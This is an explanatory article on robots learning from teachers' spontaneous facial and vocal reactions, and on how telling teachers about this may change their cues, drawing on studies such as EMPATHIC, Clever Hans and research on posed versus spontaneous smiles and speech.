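# Spontaneous and deliberate social cues when teachers know a robot is learning from them

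## Learning from a teacher's reactions, and what the teacher is told

Some robots and software agents learn from the people who watch them. Usually the person presses a button or says "good" or "bad", and the machine adjusts what it does next. Some researchers try to read the person's face, voice or posture instead, because people react to a machine's successes and mistakes even when nobody asks them to. The teacher (many papers say "trainer") is the person whose feedback or reactions train the machine, the learner is the machine, and a cue is anything the teacher does with their face, voice or body that the learner reads. Researchers who use this method have to decide what to tell the teacher about it.

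In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks, and it often got the job wrong. In one session it dropped the coffee capsule on the floor, made the motions of loading it anyway, closed the machine and brewed hot water. Someone watching said "Oh no" and explained that nothing would brew without a capsule. The robot made 43 errors in front of customers, and the researchers found a reaction on video to all but one of them. Customers grimaced at nine of the errors, and the researchers found no grimaces at other times. The arm did not learn from these reactions, but a robot that could recognize grimaces would have detected those nine errors before anyone reported them.

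### Feedback by button, and why it runs out

Unlike demonstration or advice, evaluative feedback grades what the learner has just done without showing it what to do instead. Explicit feedback is feedback the teacher gives the learner on purpose, such as a key press for good or bad. Implicit feedback is information about the teacher's evaluation in behaviour the teacher does not mean as instruction, such as the grimace at the coffee robot. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a framework for classifying feedback, describes implicit feedback as indirect and often involuntary, but the definition does not require it to be involuntary. A customer who deliberately smiles for a friend still gives the robot implicit feedback. Some researchers also use "implicit feedback" for what a teacher's silence implies, or for brain signals.

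The best-known method for explicit feedback is TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", which Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced. They suppose that the teacher carries a function H(s, a), the reward he or she would give for action a in situation s. The learner does not know H, so it builds an estimate, Ĥ, and repeats three steps:

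1. It reads the teacher's signal h for the last action.
2. If h is not zero, it computes the error h − Ĥ(s, a) and shifts the estimate to make that error smaller.
3. It looks at the new situation and takes the action for which Ĥ is highest.

If a learner playing Tetris expects +1 for a placement and the teacher's button presses add up to +3, the error is +2, and the learner then rates similar placements higher. When the teacher's total, h, is zero, the learner changes nothing, because a silent teacher may have stopped paying attention or given up.

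Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, has to add up rewards far into the future. TAMER doesn't need to, because a person who judges a move has already considered where it leads, so Knox and Stone treat each key press as a judgment of the move itself. But key presses come after a delay. In one of their tasks the learner acted about every 150 milliseconds, faster than anyone can respond with a key press, so it spread the credit for each press over the last few actions according to how likely each delay was. Matching reactions to actions is harder with facial expressions, because people also react to what they see coming.

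With this method, Tetris learners trained by nine people cleared about 66 lines a game by the third game, while a standard reinforcement learner that Knox and Stone built themselves managed about 30 after hundreds of games. But they add in a footnote that most of the teachers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, because they did not think the learner could get any better. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that people give less feedback as time goes on and that less of it is positive. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) included a point in their model at which the teacher leaves and feedback stops. The decline in feedback led Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), who ran a TAMER experiment in a science museum, to consider teachers' faces as a source of reward in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. Teachers already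 make facial expressions while they watch, without having to decide to press a button.

### The EMPATHIC study

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried to learn from people who had not been told to teach or even to react. As far as they knew, no one had tried this before. The team included Knox and Stone.

Reading faces requires a decoder, a model that turns recorded cues into an estimate of the teacher's evaluation. Training a decoder requires recordings for which the evaluation is already known. Cui and colleagues got these by giving observers a financial stake in Robotaxi, a simple simulation in which a bus drives around an eight-by-eight grid. The observer gained $6 when the bus picked up a passenger, lost $1 when it hit a roadblock and lost $5 when it hit a parked car. Each of the 17 observers, most of them computer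 science students, started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease a vehicle for each of three sessions, and exchanged the remaining chips for a gift card. The researchers could therefore fairly assume that observers thought it was bad when the bus hit a parked car.

Cui and colleagues designed the bus to drive badly. It picked at random among three plans, fetching passengers, seeking out roadblocks or seeking out parked cars, and at every step it had a one-in-ten chance of picking again. They hoped the sudden changes of course would provoke reactions. They also let each observer choose a vehicle, to raise the emotional investment, though the choice affected only how the vehicle looked. The only thing they told the observers about the cameras was that their reactions would "be recorded for research purposes".

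Before building a decoder, the six authors tested whether they could tell from an observer's face which object was worth most and which least. Each watched one episode from each observer, with colours hiding what the objects were. They scored their answers with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from 1 for the right order to −1 for the reverse, with guessing averaging 0. The six averaged 0.21. Only one, who scored 0.57, did significantly better than guessing after correction for multiple tests, and one did worse than guessing. The faces therefore held some information, but most of the authors could extract little of it.

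The decoder uses OpenFace, an existing program that measures head position and action units in each video frame. Action units are the standard codes for single visible facial muscle movements, such as a raised lip corner. A frequency analysis of head position detects nods and shakes. A small neural network takes the measurements from a short stretch of video and outputs the probabilities that the event was worth +6, −1 or −5. In the best version, the stretch starts at the event, so the estimate is available only after the face has had time to respond. To aid training, the network also had to predict which gestures two of the authors had marked by hand. It received no information about where the bus was or what it had done, so the same decoder could, in principle, work on a different task.

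One event gives only a weak hint, so Cui and colleagues combined the hints with Bayes' rule. There are six ways to assign three rewards to three objects. The learner starts by holding all six equally likely, and after each event it updates them by

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) · P(m)

where m is one of the six assignments, q is the event and x is the observer's reaction. If the bus hits a roadblock and the decoder puts most of its probability on −5, the assignments that make roadblocks worth −5 gain at the expense of the others. The most probable assignment at the end is the learner's answer.

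On episodes held out of the training data, the decoder's answers beat random guessing (p = 0.0024, or p = 0.0207 without the hand-marked gestures). However, every observer in this test had also supplied training data. The decoder did badly mostly on the observers whom the researchers had also found hard to read, possibly because some people's faces don't show much.

In a live test that came closer to the intended use, the learner watched a new person's face, updated its beliefs during the session and drove accordingly. In nine of ten sessions it earned more than a randomly driven bus, and in seven it finished with most weight on an assignment that leads to the best driving. The researchers ran this test during the COVID-19 pandemic on friends at home, who were not paid and did not get the practice drive that the original observers had. The researchers suspect that both changes hurt the results.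 Unfortunately, they do not report what the friends knew about the purpose, which matters because this was the only test in which a face could change what the learner did.

For the last test, Cui and colleagues used recordings of 14 of the original observers watching a real robot arm sort objects on a table. The observers earned $2 for each can the arm put in the recycling bin and lost $1 for anything else. The researchers ran a slightly modified Robotaxi decoder on the recordings, reduced its output to a single score for how positive a reaction looked, and averaged the score for each of eight arm movements over everyone who had watched it. The resulting ranking of the movements had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking (p = 0.034). The decoder therefore transferred to another task and a different kind of machine. But the test ranked only eight movements and pooled reactions from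 people whose faces were in its training data, so it gives little evidence of how well the decoder would read one person.

Among the marked gestures, frowns tended to follow bad events and nods to follow good ones, by about a second and a half. Smiles made up a large share of all the gestures but followed neither. This is the most important finding for anyone who wants to hand-code a decoder, and several earlier teams had assumed that a smile always means approval. Cui and colleagues say their result may be specific to their setting, but it fits older research on smiles of frustration and later results from the coffee robot. That robot's customers smiled at 60% of the errors and, outside the errors, in 62% of the interactions, though the comparison is rough because one figure counts errors and the other counts interactions. A learner that treated every smile as praise would often have registered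 praise for errors such as dropping the capsule.

### Where the method stands

The EMPATHIC results date from 2020, and later work has broadened the research more than it has improved the decoder. Knox's 2023 workshop talk, *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, presented the method again with the original findings. *RFM-HRI* (2026), a dataset of reactions to a medical robot's failures, still lists the EMPATHIC recordings among its comparisons.

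The closest follow-up is *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024), which shares an author, Qiping Zhang, with the EMPATHIC paper. EMPATHIC's observers only watched, whereas *REACT* recorded 72 people playing Space Invaders alongside a humanoid robot while grading it by keyboard, and 40 people sitting for a robot photographer. In both settings, faces became less expressive as the session went on, measured by the summed activity of facial action units. The evidence is limited because the game robot also behaved differently in the later games, and the decline in the photography sessions was slight. One reason for learning from faces is that people press feedback buttons less over time. These results weaken that reason, because facial reactions may fade too.

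Other papers use "implicit human feedback" to mean brain signals. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes a simulated robot arm that learned from decoded brain signals to move objects around obstacles. It did about as well as an arm that learned from a detailed hand-written reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) pursues the same idea and cites the EMPATHIC study.

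The best live use of faces so far relies on them only to help decide when a robot should ask a question. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) built a robot that watches its partner's face and listens to what they say while the two work together. If a reaction looks like a response to an error, the robot pauses and asks something like "Is everything going according to plan?" They compared it with a robot that waited for people to report errors, with 14 people using each. In an assembly task, the watching robot caught errors after 9.0 seconds on average, compared with 11.2 seconds for the other. It used faces and remarks for 38.5% of its detections in that task, and for 53.8% in a packing task unlike anything in the face model's training data. This approach is safe because a misread face only means the partner has to answer one question, whereas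 in a system like EMPATHIC it would directly affect what the machine learns.

Without such a check, spontaneous faces remain hard to read. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) gave competing teams webcam recordings of 45 people watching videos of robots and humans, most of which ended in failure, and asked for models that could tell from the face whether the video showed a failure. The organizers' baseline, a convolutional network, answered "failure" almost every time and scored 0.502 on a measure where chance is about 0.5. Three teams submitted valid models, and each beat a baseline on at least one of the challenge's tasks, so 0.502 should not be taken as the best current models could do. But the recordings were made in ordinary rooms, which is closer to daily life than a student in an isolated room with money at stake on the bus.

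### What the teachers knew

The EMPATHIC observers knew they were being watched. They had consented to the study, sat in a room set up for it, and read that the researchers would record their reactions in particular. Cui and colleagues did not tell them beforehand that a model would learn to read reward from their faces, so that a machine could learn from people like them, and debriefed everyone at the end. The reactions may therefore be spontaneous in the sense that nobody asked for them, but they came from people who knew they were on camera. The coffee robot's customers were in much the same position, having stepped over a taped line and past signs about the recording.

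Hiding the purpose of feedback gains nothing when people give it by key press. In *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues had 57 students give feedback by key press to a TAMER learner playing Tetris. They told 27 of them that the learner was learning from the feedback, and led the other 30 to believe that they were critiquing a recording. Some of the researchers had expected the students who knew they were teaching to slacken once the learner played reasonably well. The two groups pressed equally often and produced equally good players, and a Bayesian analysis found "no difference" more than four times as probable as a difference for both measures. Knox and colleagues concluded that honesty is still the best policy. This result can't be assumed to apply to facial expressions, because a key press is deliberate whatever the student believes about its purpose, while a grimace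 may not be.

Disclosure means telling teachers that a cue is being used to train the learner, and researchers who film faces have handled it in three ways. Cui and colleagues recorded teachers without telling them the purpose ("recorded but not told the use"). In the science-museum experiment, teachers knew that their faces counted for the learner but were not asked for any particular expression ("told the use"). In other studies, teachers use their expressions as they would use buttons ("asked to teach with the face"), which is how Cui and colleagues describe *DQN-TAMER* and an earlier study by Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton. The last two arrangements are hard to separate in practice, and Cui and colleagues put the museum experiment among the studies that asked. Filming people with no notice at all would make the cleanest comparison, but Cui and colleagues list reading reactions without consent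 among the misuses of their method. They also warn that people who know about the system might manipulate it.

A teacher's reactions may be useful to a robot because the teacher does not produce them for it. Teachers who know that the robot is learning from their faces may exaggerate, hold back or react for effect. If they do, disclosure could remove the information that made their reactions useful.

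## The difference between a spontaneous and a deliberate expression

To find out whether teachers react differently once they know a robot is learning from them, researchers need to know what made their earlier reactions spontaneous. Calling a movement spontaneous can mean that the person didn't intend it, wasn't aware of it, couldn't have stopped it, or didn't mean it for anyone. Often only some of these are true. Someone who jumps at a loud bang didn't intend to and couldn't have helped it, but knows that they jumped. Someone who groans when a coffee capsule hits the floor may not have planned the groan, but could have held it back, and might not have groaned if no one else had been there.

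A facial or vocal cue is spontaneous if it arises from the teacher's reaction without her intending it, and deliberate if she produces it on purpose. Psychologists usually call a deliberate cue posed if someone has asked for it. Awareness, control and audience still matter, because disclosure affects the teacher's cues through them. A teacher who learns that the robot is reading her face becomes more aware of her expressions, gains an audience for them, and can then use whatever control she has over them.

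Researchers who record emotional voices often ask whether the speaker felt the emotion, rather than whether she meant to show it. Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger (2017), in *The Mirror to Our Soul?*, distinguish spontaneous from posed speech by how far the voice reflects a felt emotion, and think that most everyday expressions mix the two. By that standard, a teacher who is delighted with the robot and decides to let it show is being largely spontaneous, though by the standard of intention she is not. Jürgens, Grass and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Acting Experience on Emotion Expression and Recognition in Voice*, call speech "authentic" if it comes from an unstaged situation, and say that the term does not cover what the speaker felt. Findings about "spontaneous" expressions therefore do not always concern the same thing.

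### Cues, signals and two kinds of meaning

Biologists distinguish signals from cues without referring to intention. In *Animal Signals* (2003), John Maynard Smith and David Harper define a signal as an act or structure that alters the behaviour of other organisms, that evolved because of that effect, and that works because the receiver's response evolved too. A cue is any feature of the world that an animal can use to guide what it does next. A mosquito can find a mammal by the carbon dioxide in its breath, but mammals' breathing did not evolve because of its effect on mosquitoes, so the breath is a cue. Roboticists use "cue" more loosely, for anything the robot reads.

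A frown may well be a signal between people but only a cue to a robot, since frowns did not evolve because of their effect on robots. Evolution is too slow to matter within one teaching session, but we can still ask the biologists' question of whether the teacher's reaction has its form because of its effect on the learner. If so, the reaction has begun to work like a signal, even if the teacher has never thought about it.

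In the essay "Meaning" (1957), the philosopher Paul Grice distinguished two kinds of meaning entirely by intention. If spots mean measles, the patient has measles, and it makes no sense to add "but he hasn't got measles". Grice called this natural meaning. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, but one can add that the conductor made a mistake and there are seats left. In this second kind, which Grice called non-natural meaning, someone intends to produce a belief in an audience and intends the audience to form that belief by recognizing this intention.

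Grice used a frown to test his own account. An onlooker can treat a spontaneous frown as a natural sign of displeasure, and will reach the same conclusion if the person frowns on purpose to convey displeasure. Grice argued that the intention still matters, because the deliberate frown has this effect only if the onlooker takes it as an attempt to convey displeasure. An onlooker who could see that the frown was deliberate, but had no idea why the person made it, would have little reason to believe anything about the person's mood.

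Unlike Grice's onlooker, a decoder cannot consider why somebody frowned, so it gives a deliberate frown the weight it learned from spontaneous frowns in its training data. This does no harm if the teacher frowns only when displeased. Natural meaning is also stricter than a decoder needs. In Grice's sense, a smile that comes without pleasure did not mean pleasure at all, but a decoder works with probabilities and can use a smile that accompanies approval only somewhat more often than not.

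### Three cases that strain the definitions

Suppose a teacher smiles because the robot has finally put the cup down the right way up, notices the smile, and holds it for another second so that the robot will see it. The smile begins spontaneously, but its last second is deliberate. That second also counts as exaggeration, because it shows the reaction more strongly than it would have appeared unprompted. There is some evidence that smiles can be divided this way. Schmidt, Cohn and Tian (2003), in *Signal characteristics of spontaneous facial expressions*, measured how the corners of the lips moved when people smiled alone and in company. In both settings, larger smiles were also faster, in a consistent ratio typical of automatic movements, both as the smile began and as it faded. How long the smile stayed at its peak varied much more. The participants were not holding a smile for a machine,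 but the results suggest that a decoder would do better to look at how a smile starts than at how long it lasts.

Habitual praise is harder to classify. Someone who has trained dogs for years may say "good" to a robot in a warm, rising voice without deciding to use that tone or noticing it. The word is explicit feedback, but the speaker does not intend the tone on this occasion, so it is spontaneous by the definition. Yet the tone is clearly directed at the learner, and it became a habit because dogs and children responded to it, so it would count as a signal under the biologists' question. The habit can also mislead a learner, because it can continue when there is nothing to praise, and the tone then reflects the speaker's past more than anything about the robot.

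In the remaining case, a teacher knows from the consent form that the camera feeds the learner, but becomes absorbed in the task and forgets. She then frowns unintentionally and at nobody in particular, perhaps without noticing, though she could have stopped herself had she remembered the camera. Her frown is as spontaneous as any that Cui and colleagues recorded, even though she had been told more than their observers had. Teachers are told about the camera once, at the start, but their awareness of it comes and goes. A comparison between teachers who were told and teachers who were not therefore averages over moments when the informed teachers remembered the camera and moments when they forgot it. How much the mere thought of being watched changes a person's expression is a separate question, studied in other experiments.

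### Clever Hans

The most careful early study of an involuntary cue concerns a horse named Hans. In Berlin in 1904, Hans appeared to do arithmetic, read, and tell the date, tapping out his answers with a hoof. No one found evidence that his owner, Mr. von Osten, was profiting from fraud, and Hans also answered strangers while von Osten was away. A committee of thirteen that included a circus manager looked for tricks and found none. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes how Pfungst solved the puzzle while working with the psychologist Carl Stumpf.

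Pfungst began by finding out which sense the horse relied on. In 102 tests he fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner, but in only 2 of 35 tests when he certainly could not. Pfungst then watched von Osten until he saw the cue. After asking a question, von Osten bent his head and trunk slightly forward to see the hoof better, and Hans started tapping. When the taps reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked very slightly upward, and Hans stopped. Pfungst later estimated the jerk at no more than a fifth of a millimetre, though the wide brim of von Osten's hat made it a little easier to see. Everyone who got answers from Hans made the same movement without knowing it.

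Stopwatch measurements showed that the jerk came before the horse's response, though some series for von Osten, whose movements were the hardest to see, were doubtful. Pfungst got more decisive proof by making the movements himself. If he asked for 13 and stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20. He ran 26 such tests, with similar results each time. Hans also nodded for "yes" when the questioner's head went up and shook his head for "no" when the questioner's turned to one side and then the other, so a questioner could get both answers to the same question.

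The involuntary signs were good but not perfect. Von Osten, who had years of practice, got about 90% correct answers, though only 79% when the answer was 1, because it is hard to tense up and relax again within a single tap. Pfungst was a beginner, and his record with involuntary signs improved as he went on. He gives the share of correct answers for each number from 1 to 7:

| Number asked for | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
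|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of Pfungst's tests | 49% | 92% | 89% | 86% | 74% | 62% | 53% |
| Second half | 92% | 95% | 92% | 98% | 97% | 86% | 96% |

Pfungst credits the improvement to himself, not to the horse. Voluntary signs produced no errors on numbers this small. Stumpf, who had struggled to get answers from Hans, also succeeded once he knew which movement to make.

So a deliberate version of the cue worked better than the original, but it conveyed something different. The involuntary jerk showed when the questioner believed Hans had reached the right number, so it failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. In one session, Pfungst gave Hans 21 problems without knowing the answers himself, and Hans got two right, even though some twenty people present knew the answers. The involuntary jerk followed the questioner's thoughts even when they didn't match his question.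 When Pfungst asked how many angles a hexagon has, Hans tapped 6, then 2, then 27, because Pfungst had thought of those numbers in turn. The deliberate jerk conveyed whatever Pfungst chose. Hans could not tell the two jerks apart, and had no reason to try, since he got his reward either way.

By the four questions, von Osten's jerk was unintended and unnoticed, and he did not mean it for the horse. But he badly wanted the horse to stop at the right tap. Pfungst, observing himself, described this state of mind as an inward "Thou shalt", a tension that rose with each tap and gave way at the last one, and he found that the horse went wrong if he let the tension drop. Wanting a learner to do something can therefore lead a teacher to unintentionally make the movement that prompts it. A teacher who cares a great deal about a robot's success is in much the same state.

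Once Pfungst knew that Hans was responding to involuntary signs, he still needed to study those signs in himself. He reports that he could go on giving them as before by concentrating on the number and not on the movement, though at first he found it hard to shut out what he knew. As evidence, he describes asking for 9 less 1 on a day when he was out of sorts. Hans tapped 10, then 9 six times in a row, and only then 8, which is hard to explain if Pfungst was giving the signs on purpose. Deliberate jerks also differed slightly from involuntary ones. When Pfungst tried to copy the involuntary jerk, he managed jerks almost as fine, but occasionally one came out larger and stronger than he meant, and he could judge its size only afterwards. Von Osten's jerks were more even than those of anyone else Pfungst measured.

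### Could anyone hold the movement back?

Pfungst's book on Clever Hans does not go quite as far as popular accounts, which often say that nobody could suppress the movement, even after he had explained it. In the laboratory, Pfungst played the horse, tapping with his hand while 25 people, from small children to scientists, each thought of a number. None of them knew what he was looking for, and he saw a head movement in all but two. He then asked twelve people to think of words such as "up", "down", "yes" or "no" and, from tiny movements of their heads and eyes, guessed right in 73% of 350 tests. He wrote that people he had let into the secret found these movements "very difficult and in some cases almost impossible" to inhibit, but he gives no count of how many tried or how far they got. Elsewhere he reports that when a questioner did hold the movements back, Hans failed. He also says that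 he never got much better at suppressing them.

Pfungst's last set of tests suggests that people's movements can change when they know what is being observed, even if they aren't trying to change them. He attached levers to his subjects' heads, so that a movement of a tenth of a millimetre left a trace on smoked paper, and tapped until he saw the signal. Two of the subjects, the students von Allesch and Chaym, had no idea what he was observing, and their movements stayed the same. He couldn't keep the other two, a student named von Manteuffel and the explorer Schillings, who had often shown off the horse, from learning the essentials. Pfungst thinks they were afraid that what they knew would spoil the result. They lost their concentration and became tense, and their movements dwindled. His correct readings of von Manteuffel fell from 73% in 90 tests to 20% in another 20. With Schillings they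 fell from between 75 and 100% to 23% in 35 tests.

These are the oldest figures on what happens to an involuntary cue when the person giving it finds out. They call for some caution because only four people took part, nobody assigned them to be told or not told, and Pfungst, who read their cues, knew who had been told. The direction is still striking, because von Manteuffel and Schillings wanted the experiment to work and weren't hiding anything. Awareness, rather than intention or control, explains what happened to them, and it seems to have acted by disrupting the state of mind that produced the movement.

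Another laboratory test suggests how a learner may change its teacher's cues. Pfungst asked von Allesch to think of "left" or "right" and said he would show his guess by moving his arm up for "left" and down for "right", giving a plausible reason for the arrangement. In the first three tests, von Allesch's eyes went left and right, as most people's do. From the eighth test on, with one exception, they went up when he thought of "left" and down when he thought of "right". Chaym developed a similar habit with his head, and Pfungst then read 32 of 40 thoughts correctly from the new movements. Neither von Allesch nor Chaym was aware of the change, and both regarded the arm movements as a whim. When Pfungst stopped making them, Chaym's new habit faded. Pfungst concluded that he and Schillings had acquired their own sign for "no" in the same way, by watching Hans shake his head.

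A learner may shape movements that the teacher neither intends nor notices. A robot that responds visibly to its teacher could do this too, though Pfungst showed it only with a human learner. Unintended movements can also become larger. One of Pfungst's subjects, the student Koffka, looked at one of five paper strips while Pfungst guessed which. As the strips moved closer together, Koffka started to turn his head much further than he needed to, while his eyes turned back to compensate. He did this without noticing, and Pfungst's correct guesses at the same spacing rose from 60% to 80%. The head turn would look like exaggeration to any observer, but Koffka had not decided to exaggerate.

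### Posed and spontaneous smiles

A learner could discard deliberate expressions if they always looked different from spontaneous ones. In smiles, the best-studied case, the differences are real but small. *The timing of facial motion in posed and spontaneous smiles* (Cohn and Schmidt, 2004) used software to track the faces of 81 young adults from the moment a smile began. The spontaneous smiles were smaller, and the wider they were, the longer they took to form. In deliberate smiles, size and duration were less closely related. This fits the idea that a spontaneous smile is a single automatic movement, while a deliberate smile is controlled as it forms.

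*Movement differences between deliberate and spontaneous facial expressions* (2006) reports similar differences between smiles by the same person. Researchers told participants to move particular parts of their faces, then compared their posed smiles with those that occurred spontaneously during the session. The deliberate smiles were larger, and the lips moved faster as the smiles appeared and faded. They still took longer to fade, presumably because they were larger. Unlike in earlier studies, the deliberate smiles were not more lopsided.

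For a long time psychologists relied on a different sign, the Duchenne smile, named after a nineteenth-century French physician. In this smile, the muscle around the eye contracts as well as the one that pulls up the corners of the mouth, so the cheeks rise and the skin beside the eyes crinkles. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, the traditional view was that people cannot contract the eye muscle at will, so a smile with crinkled eyes has to be real. This would be convenient for a robot, because the raised cheek is one of the action units that face-reading software already measures.

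Krumhuber and Manstead (2009), in *Can Duchenne smiles be feigned?*, tested whether people can fake the eye crinkle by having some people watch amusing material and asking others to pose a smile. Both groups produced crinkled and uncrinkled smiles in similar amounts. A team led by Sarah Gunnery has since found more evidence that the crinkle can be faked. In an account by Carnegie Mellon University, Jeffrey Girard, who studies facial behaviour, describes the literature as split, with some studies supporting the crinkle as a marker of spontaneous smiles and others showing it fail. The safe assumption for a learner is that teachers can fake the crinkle without practice. However, viewers shown a selection of Krumhuber and Manstead's smiles generally rated the posed and spontaneous ones differently, so the two kinds apparently still differed in ways people could see.

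Most of this research compares the smiles of people who are amused and not trying to smile with the smiles of people who are trying to smile without being amused. A teacher who knows about the camera will often be in between, pleased with the robot and happy to let it see that. Nobody in these studies was in that position, and there is no reason to expect such a teacher's smile to be as large and fast as a posed one.

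### Acted and natural voices

The same comparison shows weaker differences in the voice, and their size depends on how closely researchers match the recordings. Jürgens and colleagues matched theirs unusually well. They took 80 short clips of emotional speech from German radio interviews, choosing phrases of a few words that did not reveal the emotion on their own, such as "up to the crossbar". Professional actors then re-enacted the same passages, followed by people with no professional training. Both groups were told about the original situation but not which words would be used in the test.

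Pitch varied more in acted speech. It varied around its average by about 23 hertz for the real speakers, 31 for the actors and 33 for the untrained speakers. Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge that reading the lines off a sheet, rather than acting, could explain this. In other respects the untrained speakers sounded more like the real speakers than the actors did, because of the actors' trained articulation.

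Listeners made little use of these differences when judging whether speech was real or acted. The 128 people tested were right about 59.8% of the clips. They recognized 72.7% of the real clips as real, 57.5% of the professional actors' clips as acted, and 49.1% of the untrained speakers' clips as acted. Listeners tended to call clips real, which inflates the 72.7%. The result for untrained speakers matters most here, because teachers are usually untrained speakers. When ordinary people act out anger or joy in a few words of speech, listeners mistake it for real about half the time. Jürgens, Drolet and colleagues (2013), in *Encoding Conditions Affect Recognition of Vocally Expressed Emotions Across Cultures*, had found similar accuracy, 58.73%, among 120 listeners in Germany, Romania and Indonesia. Their listeners recognized anger better when it was acted and sadness better when it was real,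 so posing does not make every emotion clearer.

Juslin and colleagues got a more optimistic result from a much larger collection of 1,877 single-sentence clips, in five languages, from 23 existing sets of recordings. Six people rated how strong the emotion in each clip sounded. Posed clips were stronger on average, 1.58 against 1.28 on a scale from 0 to 4, which could explain why posed speech seems different. So the researchers drew 117 clips in which the posed and spontaneous ones were equally strong, and asked 32 students how genuine each sounded. The spontaneous clips scored 3.45 out of 4 and the posed ones 2.66. They also compared 428 clips on 13 acoustic measures, and found that posing changed the way an emotion sounded on five measures for weak emotions and on three for moderate ones. They conclude that posed and spontaneous speech differ, but in fewer ways than people assume.

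The two findings do not really conflict. Listeners who rate the genuineness of a full sentence on a five-point scale can register slight differences that they may miss when choosing between "real" and "acted" for three words. The clips in the larger collection also came from unrelated recordings, with different speakers saying different things, so something other than posing could more easily have tipped listeners off. Juslin and colleagues checked recording quality and emotional wording, and neither was associated with the ratings.

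Laughter and crying, which involve no words, seem to be more revealing. In *The neural basis of authenticity recognition in laughter and crying*, listeners rated acted laughs and sobs as clearly less authentic than real ones, and also as less contagious and less arousing. A companion study, *Pupil dilation reflects the authenticity of received nonverbal vocalizations*, describes how the researchers made the recordings. Six speakers first faked laughter, then watched videos they had said they found funny. To produce real crying, the speakers recalled upsetting events, and some of them started with posed crying to bring on real crying, so a deliberate expression could turn into a spontaneous one even in a laboratory.

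### What software makes of the difference

Software can separate posed from spontaneous smiles better than chance, but not reliably enough to be sure about a single smile. *Spontaneous vs. Posed smiles* (2016) compared several methods on UvA-NEMO, then the largest database of smiles, where guessing would be right about half the time. Cohn and Schmidt's method, which relies on how the smile starts, was 77.3% accurate. Others ranged from 71.1% to 87.0%, and the best ones used eyelid movement. *RealSmileNet* (2020) replaced the hand-chosen measurements with a single neural network that classifies smiles directly from video, and it improved on the best earlier results on three of the four databases tested.

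*Distinguishing Posed and Spontaneous Smiles by Facial Dynamics* (2017) reports that its software classified posed smiles more accurately than spontaneous ones however the images were prepared, probably because posed smiles are more conspicuous. Because there were only two classes, the software mistook a larger share of spontaneous smiles for posed ones than the reverse. A robot that used such a filter to ignore insincere smiles would also discard a good part of the spontaneous reactions it was trying to keep.

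Distinguishing spontaneous from deliberate expressions is a different task from inferring what the teacher thinks. For inference, the question is whether a decoder trained on one kind of expression works on the other. This matters when engineers train a decoder on acted emotions, which are easier to collect, and then use it on people who are not acting. It also matters in the reverse case, when they train a decoder on observers who don't know its purpose, as Cui and colleagues did, and then use it on teachers who do. The studies of smiles above don't answer this question, and neither do two recent studies of speech, although the speech studies show ways to get the answer wrong.

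Testing a decoder on a new kind of expression usually means testing it on new people as well, which can also lower its accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) audited seven published systems for recognizing emotion in speech on four collections of recordings, three of them acted. The published accuracies held up when the same speakers appeared in training and testing. When no speaker appeared in both, accuracy dropped by between 6.9 and 63.1 percentage points. Much of the systems' apparent ability to recognize emotion in acted speech came from recognizing the speaker. If a decoder trained on actors does badly on teachers, some of the loss may be due to the change of people rather than to the acting.

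Moving from acted to natural speech doesn't always hurt performance. *AffectDF* (2026), which covers the different task of detecting synthetic speech, compared fakes made from acted emotional recordings with fakes made from spontaneous emotional speech in podcasts. Several detectors did better on the spontaneous ones, even after training on acted speech. The size and direction of the gap depended on the detector and on the program that generated the fakes. This result can't be carried over to emotion recognition, but it suggests that the gap depends on the particular system, so its builders have to measure it.

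Juslin and colleagues suggest that differences between spontaneous and posed speech may explain why principles derived from actors have worked poorly for automatically classifying emotion in everyday speech. Their data also suggest a simpler reason, which is that spontaneous expressions are often weaker. They played 60 of their spontaneous clips to 17 listeners, who chose from eight emotions or "other". On average, 72% of listeners agreed on the most popular answer for the strongest clips, about the same as for posed speech, but only 46% did for the weak ones. Most of the spontaneous clips in the collection were weak, as most reactions to a robot are likely to be. A decoder that does well on actors and fails on teachers may therefore be failing because the teachers' reactions are faint, and stronger reactions might be easier to read whether or not they were deliberate.

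## How being watched or recorded changes faces and voices

How strongly a person reacts depends partly on who she thinks can see her. Psychologists call this an audience effect. *Putting the Social in Emotions*, a study of pride and embarrassment, defines it as any change in behaviour caused by believing another person may be watching. A teacher in a robot experiment may have several audiences at once. A researcher may be sitting nearby, a camera may be recording her face for someone to view later, and the robot may seem to notice what she does. Separately, she may know that her reactions are training data. People, cameras and machines that seem attentive already affect reactions that researchers describe as natural.

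### Bowlers and their friends

*Social and emotional messages of smiling* (1979), by Robert Kraut and Robert Johnston, studied smiling in bowlers. A bowler faces the pins when the ball arrives and only then turns round to her friends, so the effect of pleasure can be separated from the effect of company. Over 1,793 balls, bowlers often smiled while looking at or talking to other people, but not necessarily after a strike or a spare. In a further 166 balls, they rarely smiled while facing the pins and often smiled when facing their friends. *The Psychology of Smiling*, a popular account from All About Psychology, gives the rates of smiling after a strike or spare as 4% facing the pins and 42% after turning round.

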